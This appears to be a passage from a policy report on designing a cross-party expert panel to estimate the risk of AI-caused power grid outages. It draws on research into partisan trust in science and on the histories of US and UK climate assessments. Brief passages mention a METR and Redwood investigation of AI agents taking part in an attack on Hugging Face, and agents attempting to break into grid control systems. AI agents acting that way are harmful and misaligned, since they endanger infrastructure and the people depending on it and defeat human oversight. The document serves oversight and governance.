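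When he warned of danger, 88 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to be on the left, said he was an expert. Only 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values agreed. When the same man played down the risk, the second group was more likely to call him an expert. Participants judged experts on nuclear waste and concealed guns in much the same way.

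Impressive credentials therefore won't protect the outage panel. A legislator who thinks fears about AI are silly may decide that anybody who estimates 20 per cent can't know much about power networks. The method of choosing the panel should help a little, because each party will have named five of the experts before learning their estimates and would look odd if it later rejected its own nominee's expertise.

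Kahan's theory predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will push the two sides further apart. Sander van der Linden and colleagues have tested such messages themselves, and they reply in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that this prediction has largely failed. The evidence since then mostly supports them. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an online experiment with 10,527 people. Researchers told one group that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. They told a second group this and also that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group got neither message.

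The table shows the effect of the 97 per cent message. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts *d* into the share of the control group that a typical reader of the message would exceed, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this figure would be 50 per cent.

| What the researchers measured | Cohen's *d* | Share of control group below a typical reader |
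|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People readily corrected their idea of what scientists think, but their own beliefs barely changed, and their support for action hardly changed at all. Those on the right corrected their estimates slightly more than those on the left, mainly because they started further from the truth. Telling people that scientists also see a crisis made no further difference to their beliefs or worry.

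The participants were volunteers, 68 per cent had degrees, and only 362 lived in the United States, so the study is weak evidence about American partisans. A bigger problem is that the outage panel has no consensus close to 97 per cent to announce. Earlier research also suggests that even a little visible dissent makes such messages less persuasive. The panel will probably lose some influence on publication day by printing all ten estimates. It should accept that loss, because a panel that claimed to be united would lose far more when a member told a newspaper otherwise.

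### The cost of taking sides

The leading scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Zhang later tested the endorsement's effect on 4,260 Americans. Some read a summary of the endorsement, while a control group read about the journal's new design (Reason, 2023).

Trump supporters who saw *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden trusted the journal much less and also lost some trust in scientists in general. Zhang offered participants articles from the journal on how well Covid vaccines worked, and UnHerd reports that the endorsement cut Trump supporters' demand for its Covid information by 14.2 percentage points. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and Zhang found little evidence that anyone changed their mind about either candidate.

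The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes a separate study in which endorsements of Biden similarly reduced trust in science, especially among conservatives. People whose trust fell were also less willing to follow health advice such as wearing masks.

The outage panel's members should therefore agree not to endorse political candidates or AI bills until a year after the report. The panel will lose some good members who refuse this condition. But if one member appears at a campaign rally in the month the report comes out, the other party will attack her estimate first, and that may discredit the other nine estimates too.

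### What each party reads

Even if both parties trust science in general, they may not read the same science. In a paper published in *Science* in April 2025, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined how American policymakers cite research. Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats on congressional committees cited research almost twice as often as their Republican colleagues, and that the gap among think tanks was fivefold.

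In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined how much of this research the parties share. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science* describes the data, which include committee reports and hearings from 1995 to 2021 and documents from 121 think tanks. Policymakers made about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, but both parties cited only 6.7 per cent of the papers.

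That figure sounds worse than it is, because the average paper got only about two citations, and a paper cited once can't be cited by both parties. The differences between subjects are more revealing. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas explains that the parties want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists, whereas they share much less research on race, gender or climate.

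Citations don't show whether a party believed a study, or whether it changed any votes. Furnas points to tariffs, where economists broadly agree but he expects politicians to pick whichever facts suit them (Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025)). Still, a legislature would be lucky if rival parties argued about AI from the same numbers, as they do about tax. That is more likely to happen now than after each party has spent ten years collecting its own experts.

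### Politicians are a different audience

Legislators have staff, can question the experts in person and may have to defend their vote on television. This could make them easier or harder to persuade than the public, and the two best-known experiments on politicians suggest different answers.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish local politicians figures on public services such as schools. The politicians often misread the figures when the correct answer clashed with their views on privatisation, and extra evidence made them rely on those views more. In Brazil, however, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and the mayors' towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Privatisation divides left from right, whereas few mayors would object to reminder letters on ideological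 grounds.

The outage question currently falls somewhere in between. Party lines on AI are still loose enough that Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders called for restrictions at the same Washington event in September, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). People who haven't taken a side have less to defend, so an AI assessment could do better than the climate studies suggest. But people may take sides quickly once a finding threatens to cost a particular company money.

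### Ten members cite the same investigation

The clearest case so far of members of both parties accepting outside evidence on AI is a letter of 15 September 2026 to Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. Seven Democrats and three Republicans signed it, MeriTalk reports. The signatories based much of their argument on METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and used its figures for how many agents took part. They concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents.

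Neither party had commissioned the investigation, and OpenAI had opened its records to the investigators. That made the findings hard to dismiss as a Democratic attack on business or as company propaganda. The report focused on what the agents did and left the choice of laws to others, so a Republican could cite it without supporting a Democratic bill.

But ten members are a small part of a House of 435, and they were not a random sample. One of the three Republicans, Jay Obernolte, had already written a frontier AI bill. The letter shows that members of both parties who were already interested in AI could rely on the same facts, but not that the investigation won over anybody who had doubted those facts.

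The leaders' reactions illustrate the difference between accepting a finding and accepting a policy. On the day of the letter, Johnson called AI "serious" but objected to the remedy, saying that developers "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to WYSO. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Trump had rejected the premise the day before by calling fears about AI a "hoax". That week Johnson cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the election.

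The signatories also pressed for bills that their evidence didn't support. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists the bills, including one on AI's environmental impacts and another on publishing information about training data. Both may be good ideas, but the attack on Hugging Face is no reason to pass either. A sceptical colleague who notices this could start to distrust the investigation too, even though METR and Redwood had nothing to do with the list.

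### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Six of the ten signatories helped launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among its 26 founding members and calls this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, one of whom is a Republican, the caucus has eight Republicans among 29 members. Three of the eight represent Utah, one of the Republican states that have been passing their own AI laws.

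After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring in developers, outside experts and government officials to brief members and their staff. This would be useful because most House members might otherwise hear about the incident from the news or a lobbyist. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and co-chair, guessed in March that perhaps 25 House members were following AI policy seriously (MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*).

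*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) adds that the briefings should identify possible policy responses. It would be safer to hold two meetings. At the first, an outside investigator could explain what happened and the company could answer. At the second, a week later, members could argue about laws. If one meeting covers both, members who dislike the likely remedy have a reason to dispute the facts or stay away.

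The caucus also plans to endorse bills, write newspaper articles and hold press events. These are normal activities for a caucus, but they make it better suited to receive the outage panel's findings than to be responsible for them.

The caucus's founders don't agree on what to do, either. Whitesides, a California Democrat, calls doing nothing or banning AI a "false choice", but founding member Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence. Beyer said in March that he would gladly join a Republican bill as long as it didn't pre-empt state laws as Trump's order does. Obernolte has led the effort to pre-empt those laws and, as Lau and colleagues report, hasn't accepted Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. These disputes are mostly about institutions and values, so the caucus could still agree on how likely a blackout is. Smalley cites a poll from the caucus's announcement which found that 43 per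 cent of voters trust neither party on AI, so each party might gain more from a joint finding than from one of its own.

### Preparing the parties for the answer

As a first step towards making the outage panel's report harder to ignore, the co-chairs should ask each party's spokesperson to write down which estimates would change their position on licensing AI models and on paying to protect the grid. They should do this while the board is choosing the panel, before there are any findings. One spokesperson might say she would support licensing if at least seven members put the risk above 5 per cent, and another might promise to stop supporting it if seven put the risk below 1 per cent.

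Neither answer would cover a panel that splits five to five, so the co-chairs should also ask about that. The legislature's clerk could keep the replies sealed and publish them with the report. Politicians may refuse to answer, or name a threshold, such as 90 per cent, that no honest panel is likely to reach. Either response would at least show that their objections have little to do with the size of the risk.

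By publication day, the board's 12 politicians will have seen a draft, but other legislators won't have. Those legislators should all get the report at the same time, for example at nine in the morning, in one room with both co-chairs. Journalists could have it at noon. If one party got the report a day earlier, it could shape the first headlines, and the other would spend the week responding. Each party will also want to ask awkward questions in private, so the co-chairs could hold a closed session for each straight afterwards, using the same slides.

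The evidence should come out before any recommendations. Since the panel only estimates the risk, the legislature's own staff could publish a paper on policy options four weeks later. Lobbyists will publish their own proposals in the meantime, and some legislators will complain that the panel hasn't told them what to do. But with no official recommendations to object to during those four weeks, anyone who wants to attack the estimate has to find something wrong with it.

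Finally, the report needs a sponsor from each party to present it. An experiment by Kahan and colleagues, *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), suggests how to use them. About 1,500 Americans read arguments for and against vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. They were most divided when each argument came from the sort of person they expected to make it. They were less divided when an advocate who seemed to share their values took the side they didn't expect.

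Each sponsor should present the findings least convenient for their own party. The sponsor whose party wants licensing would explain why five members put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and the one whose party opposes it would explain why the others put it at 20 per cent. Both sponsors need the respect of their party's most sceptical members. A moderate who often votes with the other side would be easier to recruit but wouldn't persuade many people.

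### How the US lost its climate assessment team

Acceptance can also disappear after decades. A 1990 law requires the US government to produce a National Climate Assessment at least every four years. Presidents have often found the assessment inconvenient. George W. Bush's administration missed a deadline, and environmental groups had to get a court order to make it produce the overdue work. In 2018, Trump's first administration released a volume on the day after Thanksgiving, when few people follow the news. Trump told reporters he didn't believe its economic findings, but officials didn't rewrite the science.

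In April 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, telling them by email that it was re-evaluating the report's scope. It had already cancelled the contract that paid for much of the support staff, and by early July it had taken down the website that held the earlier editions. The law requires the government to deliver an assessment every four years but doesn't protect the people who write it. Because the fifth edition appeared in November 2023, the government could dismiss all the authors without missing a deadline until late 2027.

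The Energy Department then published a rival report. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream views on climate change, and they worked in private for about two months. In their report, released in July 2025, they argued that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed. The day it came out, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 scientists answered with a critique of over 400 pages.

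Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. The department disbanded the advisory group in September. In January 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up and running the group. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding anyway, relying mainly on legal arguments.

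The five researchers may still have been right about some things. If Wright had added them to the 400 authors of the official assessment, they could have argued for their views before colleagues who knew the subject, and printed a dissent if they lost. The outage panel's rules allow that. A government can still publish its own report if it prefers, but the legislature can at least write the panel's members, their budget and the publication date into the law. The 1990 act did not do this for the climate authors.

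### The end of a British consensus

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 looked much safer. A Labour government introduced it, the Conservatives supported it, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. The Act set a target for cutting emissions and created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on limits for each five-year period and reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress. In 2019, a Conservative government tightened the target to net zero by 2050.

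In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act. Theresa May, who had adopted the net-zero target as prime minister, condemned the decision. Badenoch argued that the targets made energy too expensive and that Britain's cuts did little to reduce global emissions. She objected to the policy and didn't deny that the climate is changing, but the same Act contains the target and creates the committee, so repealing it would remove both.

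A legislature that wants an AI assessment to outlast its AI policy should put the two in separate laws. The committee's defenders could fairly reply that it mattered because its advice fed directly into binding targets, and that 17 years is a long time for any cross-party agreement to last. An assessor with no link to policy is safer partly because it is easier to ignore. Separation still seems better for AI, because the parties have no agreed policy to attach an assessor to.

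### Keeping the estimate current

The outage panel's evidence about agents could be out of date within months, whereas climate scientists can publish every few years because the physics stays the same. Until a permanent office takes over, the legislature could keep the ten members on part-time contracts and ask them for a full reassessment every year, with a short update every four months in between. Each update should fit on about four pages and follow a fixed order: new evidence, each member's latest estimate, and any earlier finding that no longer holds.

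Publication dates should be fixed years in advance. If the panel could choose when to publish, an update just before an election would look like an attempt to influence the result, even if the timing was accidental.

Each update should also give the risk for the five years from its date. Suppose a member puts the five-year risk of an outage at 20 per cent, a year passes without one, and she has learned nothing new. The risk for the remaining four years is 1 − 0.8^(4/5), or about 16 per cent. If the update printed only that number, newspapers would report that the danger had fallen, when only the period had become shorter.

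Some events call for a response before the next scheduled date. The panel's two groups disagree mainly about how often agents will seriously try to enter a control system. The low group expects about one attempt every 12 years, so it puts the chance of any in the first year at only 8 per cent. The high group expects an average of about 18 a year over the whole period. Suppose it expects just one in the first year and thinks most will come later, when power companies use far more agents. It would then put the chance of at least one attempt in the first year at 63 per cent.

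A legislator who thinks each group is equally likely to be right could update like this:

- If an attempt occurs, the chance that the high group is right rises to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.08), or about 89 per cent.
- If none occurs, it falls to 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.92), or about 29 per cent.

A single confirmed attempt would therefore justify an early update within, say, three weeks, while a quiet year can wait for the normal schedule. The calculation also shows why members should write down at the start how many attempts they expect in each year. Otherwise, the high group could explain away any number of quiet years by saying that the attempts are still to come.

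Other triggers could be a plan by power companies to connect a new agent to their control systems, or a developer's withdrawal from the access agreement. Any three of the ten members should be able to call for an early update, because if it took seven, the members chosen by one party could block it. Some early updates will have to conclude that nothing has changed.

The panel will also make mistakes, and it should keep a public list of them. In 2007, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When an Indian government paper disputed its claims in 2009, the IPCC's chair dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The error concerned one paragraph in a report of nearly 1,000 pages and didn't affect the main conclusions, but opponents used it against the IPCC for years, and the chair's reply made the damage much worse. The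 IPCC later adopted a formal procedure for handling reported errors.

Each entry in the outage panel's list of errors should give the original statement, the correction, who found the mistake and whether any member changed an estimate because of it. The list should include forecasts that turned out to be wrong, such as an expected number of break-in attempts that was ten times too high. Opponents will quote the list, but they would find the errors anyway, and a legislator is more likely to forgive a mistake if she first hears about it from the panel.

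### Signs of failure

An assessment can lose its independence or its readers gradually, and each step may have an innocent explanation. The legislature should decide in advance how it will respond to each step.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the legislature should do |
|---|---|---|
| The panel misses a publication date | A company sent its records late | Publish the finished parts on the day, with a written reason and a new date. Hold a hearing if it happens twice. |
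| A director or member leaves without explanation | Illness or a better job | Let the person speak to both party leaders in private, then have the party that made the appointment choose a successor from the same screened list. |
| The government publishes a competing report | It answers a different question | Ask both sets of authors for a joint page on where they differ and why. |
| Old editions or data disappear | Someone is moving the website | Deposit every edition in several libraries from the start, including one abroad. |
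| A definition changes between editions | The panel has better data | Print the estimate under both definitions for a year. |
| One party stops attending briefings | A clash with a vote | Ask its leaders which finding or procedure they object to. |
| Both parties praise the report and nobody cites its numbers | Other business is more urgent | Require ministers to state the current estimate when they introduce an AI bill. |

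A single sign is weak evidence, but several within a few months are much stronger evidence. For example, the US government dismissed its climate report authors, took down their earlier work and published a rival report between April and July 2025. CAISSI already shows two of the signs, since it has stopped publishing its safety reports and has lost two directors this year.

A competing report may be the hardest problem to avoid. PCAST is studying AI risks to infrastructure for the White House, and the Super Intelligence Force owes Trump a report by February. If Congress commissioned its own assessment, the country could soon have two or three official answers to similar questions. Members of Congress could reduce the confusion by sending PCAST their definition of a serious outage now and asking it to estimate the probability of one over the same five years that Congress's assessment would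 cover. If the answers differed, both parties would at least know that the assessors disagreed about the risk and hadn't just measured different things.
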